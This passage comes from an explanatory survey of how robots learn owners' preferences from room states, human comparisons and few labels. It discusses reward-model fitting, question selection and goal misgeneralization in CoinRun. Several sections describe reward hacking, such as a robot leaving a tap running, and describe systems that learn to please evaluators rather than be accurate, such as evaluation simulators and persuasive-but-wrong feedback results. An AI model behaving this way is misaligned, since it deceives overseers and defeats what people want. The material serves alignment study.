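According to Lindner and Shah, teaching a Cheetah to run forwards from human comparisons of video clips takes about 750 comparisons. Learning from a state takes none, which makes it attractive for a robot that can get only fifty answers from people. But the single state in these experiments came from a policy that already performed the skill in the same body. A household robot would have to learn from rooms arranged by a person whose body differs from its own, and then work out what that person's reward implies for its own actions.

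The learned rewards for these skills were also fragile, as proxy rewards often are. The policies that Deep RLSP trained briefly while learning the rewards resembled the original skills, but policies trained for longer on the same rewards made the Cheetah jump erratically, fall over or do forward flips.

### What a room does not show

The observed state contains no more information than the behaviour that produced it, so learning from states has every ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as well as several problems of its own.

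A robot has to know what would have happened without people. If it doesn't know that dust settles by itself, it may conclude that the owner of a dusty shelf put the dust there on purpose. RLSP had the true transition probabilities and Deep RLSP had a simulator, so both avoided this difficulty. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model, the resulting policies worked inside the model but not in the actual environment. They also found it hard to train good inverse models. The obstacle is more practical than permanent, because a robot can learn how dust settles without knowing anything about values.

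RLSP treats the observed state as the end of the owner's plan. If the owner has covered the furniture with sheets to paint a room, a robot that arrives before the painting is finished may infer that the owner likes to keep the furniture covered. Shah and colleagues expected that observing only part of a long plan could lead to bad inferences, but they did not know how serious the problem would be outside their grid worlds.

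Both algorithms assume that one person shaped the state. Suppose one flatmate opens the kitchen window whenever they pass and the other closes it. The robot finds the window open or closed depending on who passed last, and infers that a single owner prefers it that way. Lindner and colleagues note that people constrain each other's actions, and that such settings will probably require new algorithms.

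Their paper also mentions Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot cannot tell from the room how clean he would like it to be. In principle it could take his lack of time into account, but it would need to know how busy he has been, how much he dislikes cleaning and what he did instead. The inference works best for preferences that people can satisfy with little effort, such as not breaking a vase, and worst for the chores they would most like to hand over to a robot, because they have often left those undone.

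Shah and colleagues point out that RLSP would not infer preferences for conditions that people value but did not create. For example, people want the air to contain oxygen, but nobody acted to put it there. They consider the problem minor for household robots but potentially important for more capable systems. A robot that vacuums a flat has little effect on the atmosphere, whereas a system that manages industrial plants could change it without having seen any evidence that people mind.

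### Reading rooms and files with language and vision models

RLSP and Deep RLSP have few direct successors. Most researchers who have since tried to infer preferences from scenes use language and vision models instead of simulating the past. These models have learned from text and images how people usually arrange things.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement*, start from nearly the same idea as Shah and colleagues, that the layout of a home already contains enough information about its owner's preferences. Their system represents a home as a graph of objects and the relations between them. The vision-language model GPT-4V infers what each piece of furniture is for from its surroundings. For example, it may infer that a table by the front door is for keys and shoes, or that the owner uses a trunk as a table. The model scores each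 object's current location from 0 to 100, and objects scoring 50 or less count as misplaced.

The researchers scattered objects at random in eight simulated homes to create more than 4,000 messy scenes. The system identified misplaced objects with 82.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.7 per cent for the earlier method Housekeep and 57 per cent for random guessing. It still reached 77.4 per cent without the analysis of surroundings, so much of the performance came from the model's general knowledge and the basic graph. Annotators voted on where objects belong, and no owner was involved, so the experiment shows that the system can recognise an unusual location but not that it can tell what a particular owner wants.

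*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) tests models against individual people's preferences. Seventy-two online workers each arranged household objects six times in pictures of places such as pantries, fridges and bathroom cabinets. A model was then given five of a person's arrangements and part of the sixth, and had to place the missing objects. The paper's own method, ContextSortLM, uses a language model to summarise the earlier arrangements as a list of acceptable places for each kind of object. It put 59 per cent of the objects where the person had put them. TidyBot-Random, which uses one earlier arrangement but not the current scene, reached 44 per cent. ConSOR, which uses only the current scene, reached 37 per cent in familiar types of environment and 31 per cent in new ones.

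ConSOR's task is the closest to RLSP's because it has to work from a single state. ConSOR is also a smaller model without a language model's general knowledge, so its low score does not show that a single state contains little information. Each item already on the shelves is evidence of where the rest go, and when the shelves were quite full, ConSOR made about as many errors as TidyBot-Random.

People were also less consistent than the artificial users in earlier datasets. The same person might put the peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions, so a mismatch is not always an error. When 108 other people judged the results, they tolerated many variations but objected to irrelevant objects in places with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. ContextSortLM can also mistake an accident for a preference, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge.

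Computer files are another kind of state that people leave behind. In *HippoCamp*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built three collections, totalling more than 2,000 files, from the real files of several people. They asked AI agents factual questions and questions about the user's habits and preferences. The best system, ChatGPT's agent mode, correctly answered 62.8 per cent of the factual questions but only 48.3 per cent of those about habits and preferences. Newer models would probably do better, but some mistakes show why the task is hard. When asked what the user did each week for their health, the best system found real health records and described the routine of the user's pet. Another agent made up a health journal and then reported that it could not open the file.

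The agents did best on the files of a lawyer, which were mostly formal documents, and worst on those of a student, whose photos and messages involved many other people. On factual questions, the best system's accuracy fell from 90.3 per cent for the lawyer to 31.2 per cent for the student. The same problem arises when several people share a home, because an agent has to know who left a trace before it can infer a preference from it.

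*FileGram* (Liu, Tian et al., 2026) compares finished files with records of how they were produced, as evidence of a user's habits. A language model played 20 users with different working habits, each carrying out 32 tasks, and memory systems then answered questions about the users. A system that kept statistics on operations, such as how often a user edited a file or how deeply they nested folders, scored 59.6 per cent. The best system based on written summaries scored 49.9 per cent, and a model with no information about the user scored 25.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the content of a workspace is a weaker signal of personal habits than a record of operations. Two users can produce similar reports, one through dozens of small edits and the other in a single draft, and the finished files may not show the difference.

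That result concerns working style, which is easier to see in actions than in results. A user's preferences about the content of a final report may be clearer from the report itself. The users were also simulated, with habits set by profiles the researchers had written. On screen recordings of real people acting out such profiles, every system scored below 10 per cent.

None of these four projects calculates how likely the observed scene would be if the person wanted something else. That comparison lets RLSP treat an intact vase in a busy hallway differently from one on a shelf nobody goes near. A language model may have learned that hallway vases are easy to break, and could perhaps supply the knowledge of everyday change that Shah and colleagues had to write by hand. But even a good model of the past would not show whether Bob likes his room as it is or has been too busy to tidy it, though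 asking him one question would.

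## How far a small number of human answers can go

A robot could find out whether Bob likes his room untidy by asking one question, but it would need answers to thousands of such questions in a home, and the owner will answer perhaps fifty. The robot therefore has to apply each answer to many situations. Usually, it fits a *reward model*, a function that predicts how much the owner would value any step, including steps nobody has asked about. The robot then trains on these predictions without taking more of the owner's time.

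### Learning a reward model from comparisons

People judge more consistently when they compare two pieces of behaviour than when they score one, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their method shows a person two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and asks which is better. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives the probability of each answer:

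P(A preferred to B) = exp(r̂(A)) / (exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B)))

Here r̂(A) is the sum of predicted rewards over the steps in clip A. The formula is the Boltzmann-rational model from inverse reinforcement learning with β = 1, applied to a choice between clips. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose that in clip A the robot carries a cup straight across a white rug, and in clip B it goes round. The reward model prefers the quicker route and predicts totals of 2 for A and 1 for B, so it gives A a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. The owner chooses B. The fitting step adjusts the model to reduce

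loss = −Σ ln P(the answer the person gave)

where the sum runs over all answers so far. This answer contributes −ln 0.27, or 1.31, whereas a choice of A would have contributed 0.31. To reduce the loss, training raises r̂(B) and lowers r̂(A), both in proportion to 0.73, the probability the model had given to the wrong answer. An answer that the model already predicted with 99 per cent confidence hardly changes it.

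Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. The predicted probability of any answer then never falls below 5 per cent, which limits the damage from a single mistaken answer.

The owner's choice of B does not show which steps made B better. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) describes the same difficulty for comparisons of whole episodes, where each comparison gives only one bit of feedback for all the steps. The model can identify the rug as the problem only after several comparisons in which the rejected clips have little else in common.

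Comparisons cannot reveal some properties of the reward. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted answers stay the same. The added reward does no harm if every task lasts a fixed time, but it would give a robot that can finish early a reason to delay. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a learned reward as one member of a class of functions that all predict the same answers.

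In Christiano and colleagues' method, three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and trains on the predicted reward, a person compares clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. As the agent improves, it produces new kinds of clips, and the person's comparisons of them change the reward it trains on.

With 700 human answers per task, training on a reward learned from those answers nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. The researchers had removed the rule that ends an episode when a robot falls over, because the ending would have given the agent information about the task. In seven Atari games they used 5,500 answers per game, with mixed results. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it did better than an agent trained on the game's own score, because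 people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. The answers covered less than 1 per cent of the agents' experience. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, by giving 900 answers themselves in under an hour.

### What the answers can tell apart

Those numbers are much larger than fifty, and information theory gives some idea of how far they could fall. Ten answers that are always right can single out one candidate reward function among 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if each question splits the remaining candidates in half. If each answer is right only 90 per cent of the time, it carries at most

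1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

so reliably finding one candidate among 1,024 takes at least 10/0.53, or 19 answers.

That minimum assumes ideal questions. A simpler plan is to ask each of the ten questions three times and take the majority answer. This uses thirty answers and gets all ten right only 75 per cent of the time. Asking each question five times uses all fifty answers and succeeds 92 per cent of the time.

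An answer that is hard to predict can still be useless. If every remaining candidate predicts that the owner is equally likely to prefer either clip, the answer carries no information about which candidate is right.

Human answers cannot distinguish between candidate reward functions that predict the same answers to every question the robot asks. Suppose the owner's reward is a weighted sum of sixty features, one for each object in the flat. Each comparison tests one combination of the weights, so fifty comparisons test at most fifty independent combinations. That leaves at least ten independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the probability of any answer, however many times the robot repeats the same questions.

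### Exploring first and asking afterwards

As with paying to observe a reward, the robot can explore the flat first and ask its questions afterwards. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many answers such a plan needs. Their proof rests on three main assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with d features at each step, and only the weights are unknown.
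- The person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- Some procedure can learn the transition probabilities accurately enough without a reward.

Their algorithm, REGIME, begins by exploring and building a model of the transitions. It then uses this model to plan the comparisons. Let φ(π) be the features that policy π is expected to produce over a whole task. The algorithm looks for two policies, π⁰ and π¹, that maximise

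xᵀΣ⁻¹x, where x = φ(π⁰) − φ(π¹)

The matrix Σ records which differences earlier pairs have tested. After each choice, the algorithm adds xxᵀ to Σ and looks for the next pair.

Suppose the only features are rug crossings and noise, and Σ starts as the identity matrix. A pair of policies that differ by one rug crossing scores 1, and so does a pair that differ by one unit of noise. Once the algorithm has chosen the rug pair, another like it scores 1/2, so the algorithm chooses the noise pair next.

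The robot carries out each pair of policies once and records what happens. The owner sees the recordings and answers all the questions only after the robot has finished every pair. The algorithm then fits the weights to the answers and picks the policy that its model predicts will score best.

None of the steps before the questions depend on the reward, so a second owner could answer questions about the same recordings and get a different policy, provided the same features matter to both owners. Several people can also answer the questions at the same time, since no question depends on an earlier answer.

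To find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best, in an environment with S states and A actions, REGIME needs on the order of

Human answers: κ²d² / ε²
Pairs of recordings: (S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε²

These expressions leave out constants, logarithms and the length of the task. An earlier algorithm by Aldo Pacchiano and colleagues asked for a human answer on every pair it recorded, so it needed the larger number for both recordings and answers. In REGIME, the number of answers depends on how complicated the reward is, not the flat. If the number of states doubles, the first term in the number of recordings quadruples, but the number of answers stays the same.

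The factor κ reflects how little a person reveals by choosing between two very unequal options. If one recording is far better, the owner almost always picks it, and the choice hardly shows how much better it is. When the total reward of a task is at most 1, κ is about 5. When it can reach 5, κ is about 150, which makes κ² almost 900 times as large. Zhan and colleagues avoid some of this growth in a variant where the person compares two actions in the same situation, because one action seldom makes as large a difference as a whole task. But the person then has to judge how well things could go after each action.

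The bound is far too loose for deciding how many human answers to collect. With ten features, κ at 5 and ε at 0.1, the expression for human answers comes to about 250,000. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, useful mainly for showing which quantities increase the number of answers.

REGIME is also hard to run. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) points out that finding the policies with the highest xᵀΣ⁻¹x is computationally intractable in general, even in a small environment with known transitions. The paper's method replaces that search with randomness.

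### Choosing the questions

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' algorithm randomly draws reward weights from the range that still fits the person's answers and trains a policy on them with ordinary RL. It records the behavior of this policy and of another trained on the current best estimate of the weights. It repeats these steps without asking any questions until the recordings contain enough new information, then selects which pairs of recordings to show the person.

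The algorithm selects pairs using *D-optimal design*, a statistical method for planning experiments. It chooses the pairs that most increase the determinant of a matrix V, which is built from the differences x in the same way as Σ. A larger determinant means a smaller volume of weights that fit the answers. In the example with two features, V starts as the identity matrix. Two questions about the rug change its diagonal to 3 and 1, giving a determinant of 3. One question about the rug and one about noise change it to 2 and 2, giving a determinant of 4, so the algorithm asks about both. It stops early if the selected pairs provide as much information, by this measure, as asking once about every pair in the batch.

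In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, this method matched an agent trained on the true reward. That agent read its reward 4,915,200 times, while the researchers' basic algorithm used at most 150 answers and the version with D-optimal design used significantly fewer. The researchers generated these answers from the task's built-in reward function instead of asking people. They also cite a proof that, in the worst case, the number of questions needed to keep regret low is proportional to the number of rounds. The saving therefore depends on the problem being easier than the worst case, and balancing a pole is one of the simplest tasks in robotics.

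Another approach decides whether to ask a human about each pair of recordings as it comes up. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, draw random reward models from the current range of uncertainty and ask only if their predictions for the pair differ enough. Each pair contains one recording of the newest policy and one of the policy before it, because two recordings of the same policy become more alike as it settles. Wu and Sun prove that the algorithm comes close to the best possible trade-off between regret and the number of questions when the environment has a suitable linear structure.

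Human answers are most useful when they could change what the robot does. The OPRIDE algorithm (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for disagreement between value functions instead of reward models. Suppose one value function gives recordings A and B values of 8 and 6, while another gives them 5 and 3. Both put A ahead by 2, so asking a person to compare the recordings would not help show which function is more accurate. If the first gave values of 8 and 3 and the second gave 4 and 6, they would disagree about which recording is better, and a person's answer would help decide between them.

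OPRIDE got strong results with as few as ten questions on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. Its only other data is a fixed set of recordings without rewards, which limits what the answers have to determine.

A well-chosen question can still fail if the person does not notice what it is about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) aim comparisons at the features that a person's earlier teaching left unclear, and add an explanation that tells the person what to look at. In simulation, when there were few questions, aiming them this way did up to 30.8 per cent better than a standard selection method.

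The benefit of choosing questions carefully varies a lot between tasks. Christiano and colleagues selected clips on which the predictions of several reward models differed, but in some tasks this gave worse results than random selection. A possible reason is that the predictions differ most for strange behaviour, which may have little to do with the task.

### From thousands of answers to hundreds

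*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) has the agent explore before a person gives feedback. An untrained agent moves at random, so clips of its early behaviour give a person little to judge. PEBBLE therefore first rewards the agent for reaching novel states, a form of intrinsic motivation. The reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the states already recorded. The agent's behaviour soon becomes varied and more coherent, and a person can then compare clips of it.

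PEBBLE also reuses old experience. It stores every step the agent has taken and recalculates all their rewards each time the reward model changes, so one new human answer can change what the agent learns from its entire history. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, this relabelling improved performance significantly, and the exploration phase improved it further.

On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers did as well as the same learning algorithm with the true reward. Lee and colleagues also tested it with 700 and 400 answers. A program gave all these answers by comparing the true rewards of the clips. In separate experiments, the researchers answered the questions themselves. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 answers, a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50. Christiano and colleagues had used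 900 answers for the backflip.

These results used 50 answers, the same number the household robot gets, but in each case an agent in a simulator learned a single movement, and the people answering had designed the algorithm. The researchers also found that a two-legged robot trained on a benchmark's own reward function got top scores by walking on one leg, but learned to walk on both with 200 human answers.

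Later work suggests that few answers are enough mainly when the agent has another source of information. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds a learned correction to a rough reward function written by an engineer. Five volunteers gave 400 answers to train a simulated robot arm to open a window, at a rate of 20 answers per 10,000 steps over the first 200,000 steps. PEBBLE performed poorly with this many answers, while the agent that also had the rough reward learned faster and succeeded more often. The volunteers could see each clip's total reward on the screen as a loose guide, so their answers may have been more accurate than an ordinary owner's.

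*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) used real people throughout to train an agent to drive a simulated racing car. A *world model*, a learned simulator, was first trained on 600 recorded drives. A person then drove inside the world model for about five minutes, sometimes going off the road on purpose, and compared pairs of clips from these drives. The agent could therefore learn that leaving the track was bad without having to do so outside the world model.

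The person also marked any clip that was unsafe. The reward model was trained to predict the person's answer with probability 1 if safety decided the comparison, and 0.75 otherwise. The model predicts 0.75 when the clips' total rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, whereas training toward a target of 1 keeps increasing the difference. Safety therefore influences the learned reward more than factors such as speed do.

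With 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, the car left the road significantly less often than it did after training on plain comparisons, though it also covered less track. It drove only slightly worse when the researchers falsified 60 per cent of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. But the method failed once more than about 15 per cent of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. An owner who misjudges which of the robot's habits are dangerous could cause the same kind of failure.

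The researchers also recorded the 600 drives by playing the game themselves, so the 500 answers were only part of what people contributed. The car still drove fairly well with a world model trained on 25 drives, but not with one trained on ten.

UBP2, from Nabail and colleagues, starts without recordings, a world model or a rough reward. The agent plans by scoring possible sequences of actions on predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, how the environment will respond, and long-term value. The bonus leads the agent to unfamiliar situations while someone can still answer questions about them. After the last answer, the agent drops the bonus and follows its learned policy. With a simulated rater that used the true reward, UBP2 learned Meta-World tasks from less experience, on average, than the earlier methods.

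OPRIDE chooses uncertain recordings to ask people about, but afterwards it uses a smaller discount factor wherever its value estimates disagree most, so that uncertain future rewards count for less. Once no more human answers will correct the reward model, a high but uncertain prediction is more likely to be a mistake that the agent will exploit.

### Why a well-fitted reward model can produce a bad policy

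Suppose the owner compares clips of the robot washing up. Water runs in most of the good clips, and the reward model learns to give 1 point for every step with the tap on. It makes a mistake only when the tap runs over an empty sink, which is worth 0 to the owner. This happens in one step out of 10,000 in the clips, so the model's average error is 0.0001. But a robot trained on this model can earn the maximum reward by leaving the tap running over an empty sink all day, and the model is then wrong at every step.

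Lukas Fluri and colleagues studied this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They proved that a sufficiently low average error does guarantee a good policy if the data cover every state and action. A short calculation shows how low it may have to be. Let ε now be the average error and p the smallest share of the data that any combination of state and action receives. The error for any one combination is then at most ε/p. Over time this can shift the return of a policy by at most ε/(p(1 − γ)), so the policy that looks best loses at most

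2ε / (p(1 − γ))

compared with the policy that really is best. With 10,000 equally common combinations and γ at 0.9, keeping the loss below 1 point out of a possible 10 requires an average error below 0.000005.

They also proved that for any fixed average error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model can be that accurate and still lead to a policy with high regret. This can happen whenever the steps of a harmful policy make up a smaller share of the data than the permitted error, because the model can overrate all of those steps and stay within the limit. Collecting different data may only shift the problem to another harmful policy. If an environment has more than a hundred harmful policies with no steps in common, at least one of them will make up less than 1 per cent of any dataset. Penalising the agent for departing from a trusted policy, as developers often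 do with language models, does not remove the problem in general.

These theorems show that a bad reward model can pass the test, but they don't show that training will usually produce one. However, an agent trained on predicted reward is drawn to whatever the reward model overrates, so the model's mistakes matter more than you would expect from their share of the data. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the human answers at the start of training. In Pong, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly.

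A reward model that worked for one agent can also fail when used to train another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied what happens when researchers reuse a learned reward function to train a new, randomly initialized policy. They argue that most earlier work measured only how well an agent performed when it was trained alongside its reward model. Such an agent may do well because new human answers kept correcting the model during training. A new agent can reach states that those answers never covered.

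Asking the owner again during training corrects many of these errors. Once the robot starts leaving the tap on, its new clips show water running into an empty sink. The owner prefers almost anything else, so the predicted reward for leaving the tap on falls. Overrating tends to be corrected this way because the robot keeps producing the overrated behaviour, which gives the owner more chances to judge it.

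When the reward model underrates a behaviour, the robot avoids it, so people get no chance to correct the mistake. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that the owner dislikes open windows, the robot leaves them shut and no clip shows an open one. The bonus for uncertainty in UBP2 and the random reward weights of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues both give an agent some reason to try underrated behaviour. Neither method helps when the owner cannot see the problem in the clip, such as a mess under the sofa, and a new answer comes too late if the robot has already broken a vase.

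Zhan and colleagues can ask people all their questions at once because they assume that the features are known and that exploration has covered them. If the robot knows that only rug crossings and noise matter, it can work out its owner's view of a new route from answers about old ones. Christiano and colleagues' neural network had no list of relevant features, and the early clips in the Pong experiment came from an agent that could barely play. A robot without a reliable list of features has to save some of its questions for later.

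Christiano and colleagues roughly halved the rate at which they asked for human feedback each time the agent's total experience doubled, so each doubling got about the same number of answers. The household robot's experience doubles about ten times between its first thousand steps and its first million. Fifty answers would therefore allow five per doubling, and the last five would have to cover half a million steps.

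## Using a few labels to select a concept the agent has already learned

Each of the fifty answers could settle thousands of cases if the robot already had the right concept. Suppose it has spent months predicting what happens in the flat, and its neural network now distinguishes things that someone will come back for, such as a half-built toy castle or an open book, from things that nobody wants any more. An owner who answers "leave it" about the castle and "clear it away" about a crisp packet has told the robot something about nearly every object in the flat. Machine-learning researchers call such answers *labels*, because each one attaches a judgment to an example.

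Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, built a cautiously hopeful argument on this idea. It has three premises:

- A system that predicts the human world well will contain a compact representation of what people value.
- A few labels, even poor ones, can direct a later stage of training to that representation.
- The resulting agent will pursue what the representation stands for.

Wentworth estimated a 70 per cent chance, roughly, that the compact representation exists and, if it does, a 10 to 20 per cent chance that the rest of the argument works. Together these give the whole argument about a 10 per cent chance. These guesses predate the experiments described below.

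### Whether a good predictor contains what people value

A model can predict accurately and still have no identifiable concept that a few labels could select. A simulation of every molecule in the flat, including the owner's, would predict all the owner's complaints, but nobody could point to the part of it that represents what the owner wants. Nor could anyone point to the part of a molecular simulation of a forest that represents trees. But many neural networks trained on images have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees.

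Wentworth's explanation is that networks have limited capacity, so they keep the information that helps to predict things far away. Knowing that something is a tree helps to predict what other trees across the valley are like, but knowing the position of each of its cells doesn't. A concept that summarises everything relevant at a distance is a *natural abstraction*, and Wentworth expects networks of many designs to learn the same ones. What the owner wants might be such a concept, because a single fact about it can explain the detour round the vase, the padded box on moving day and the shout when the robot comes too close.

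Unlike a tree, a value is a property of a person rather than an object, and Wentworth concedes that nobody knows what kind of mathematical structure to look for. Wentworth has since defended the narrower claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but is less sure that the values themselves are. Training a network to predict its observations also does not reward it for representing wishes that never affect those observations. Because an owner's behaviour depends on both wants and habits, a network that predicts it well may not represent the two separately.

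### The pointers problem

People's values concern things in their own picture of the world. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* represents a person as choosing the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | a]

X stands for the variables in the person's own model of the world, and u gives the value of each combination of them. The model also supplies the probabilities. Most of these variables are *latent*, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. For example, the person cares about whether a child is happy, but their eyes receive only light.

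The owner wants the child to be happy, not just look happy, so the robot should serve the true values of X instead of the owner's estimates of them. But X is defined inside the owner's model, and parts of it may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. A robot that plans with the owner's model will repeat the owner's mistakes about the world. If it plans with its own more accurate model, that model may not contain the things some of the owner's values are about.

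This can happen without ghosts. Suppose the vase in the hallway belonged to the owner's grandmother. The robot's model includes the vase's shape, weight and position, which is all it needs to predict how the vase falls. If the robot breaks the vase and replaces it with an identical one, its model shows the room unchanged, but the owner has lost an heirloom. No number of labels can direct the robot to "the vase my grandmother owned" if its model leaves out who owned what. Training will select the closest concept available, such as "a vase of this shape in the hallway".

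The problem also affects how people produce labels. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the person notices it and ranks the world low only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. If people ranked the AI's actions instead, they would have to foresee the consequences, and they might lack the concepts to understand some actions, just as someone in the Middle Ages could hardly have understood plans for genetic engineering well enough to rank them.

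Wentworth thinks some pointers do work. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that studying one tree helps predict others. For the household robot, this suggests that labels will transfer best for patterns that recur and have physical effects, such as "fragile" or "asleep", and worst for values that depend on an object's history or the owner's beliefs about it.

### Two concepts that fit the same labels

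Even if the robot has learned the right concept, it may have learned others that fit the labels equally well. For example, "what the owner wants" and "what the owner would rate highly" lead to the same labels whenever the owner sees the whole result and judges it correctly. The table shows a few cases.

| What the robot did | Does the owner want it? | Would the owner rate it highly? | What a label that separates the two would require |
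|---|---|---|---|
| Put the toys in their box | Yes | Yes | Impossible here, since both concepts agree |
| Tipped the toys onto the floor | No | No | Impossible here, since both concepts agree |
| Pushed the mess under the sofa | No | Yes | The owner looks under the sofa before answering |
| Threw out an important letter with the junk mail | No | Yes | The owner finds out that the letter came |
| Moved medicine out of a child's reach | Yes | No, because it seems to be missing | The owner hears the reason before answering |

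The owner may never provide the labels that would distinguish the concepts, because they take extra work or depend on facts only the robot has. If the owner answers without looking under the sofa, the label supports the wrong concept.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) formalizes the problem for AI systems that answer questions. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right because the code is simple. A model can fit these labels perfectly by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would say. The two policies differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The paper calls an answer *honest* if the model considers it the most probable one. A model that gives the answer the evaluator would believe is an *evaluation simulator*.

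One proof shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, every fully capable model is an evaluation simulator. A second proof shows that if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, as long as the training method doesn't favor some models over others that perform equally well.

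Wentworth hopes that training favours concepts the network already represents, because using one is easier than building a new one. The theorem does not rule this out, but it also gives no reason to expect that training will favour the right concept. A network that has seen many ratings may represent "what people rate highly" as compactly as it represents the right concept.

Such a preference could help at first and then fail as labels accumulate. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of "what the owner wants" and assumes that one label in ten is randomly wrong. The owner overlooks hidden mess nine times in ten. If the owner calls a room with hidden mess "tidy", that label has probability 0.1 under the right concept and 0.9 under its rival, so it favours the rival by 9 to 1. One such label reduces the odds to 20 to 9, and a second makes them 81 to 20 in favour of the rival.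 If one room in fifty has hidden mess and the other rooms don't separate the concepts, the robot still favours the right concept about three times in four after fifty labels. After 500 labels, it almost always favours the rival.

More labels of the same kind can therefore make the result worse. Wentworth describes a window in which labels are good enough to direct the learner to human values but too noisy for it to learn how people produced them, and warns that it may not exist. The harm in this calculation comes from systematic errors, not random noise.

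Feedback can reward the rival concept in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no more accurate. Wentworth expected this to be the main way the hopeful argument would fail. Developers who keep whichever systems seem to work will also keep systems that only appear to work.

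### What CoinRun showed

In the best-known experiment on rival goals, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels of a simple video game called CoinRun (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The agent started on the left, had to avoid monsters and obstacles, and earned 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level, and 200 million steps of training could not distinguish between them. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

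An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with a baseline of 55.5 per cent. According to the paper, the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the difference.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

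The share of training levels that must distinguish the intended goal from a similar one depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested three similar maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to seek the cheese rather than the corner only when the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of training levels. In another game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and it was enough for about 1 per cent of levels to have the cheese away from the dish.

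Abdel Sadek and colleagues also explain why training levels that separate the true goal from a rival may have no effect if they are rare. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the levels separates the two goals. An agent that pursues the rival goal loses at most α on average. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, the agent may be pursuing the rival goal when training stops. For example, if α is 0.02 and ε is 0.05, an agent could fail on every level that separates the goals and still count as well trained.

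Which of the rival concepts the agent adopts depends on what its network picks up most easily, which is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went by colour and chose the gem. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape generally mattered more than colour.

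Brown and Young trained most of these agents on two goals in succession. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features absent from the second goal. A feature shared by both goals became more important and made new features harder to learn. For example, an agent that learns to reach red crosses and then red diamonds will care less about the diamond shape than if the crosses had been another colour. Reversing the order of the goals could significantly change the final preferences. The same labels may therefore select different concepts in two robots with different training histories.

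The CoinRun results also cast doubt on the premise that an agent will pursue the concept its labels select. Training used the agents' value function to improve their policy, and that function gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the states its value function rated highest. A value function that had learned the right goal might have influenced the policy just as little in new situations.

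### Finding the cases that separate the goals

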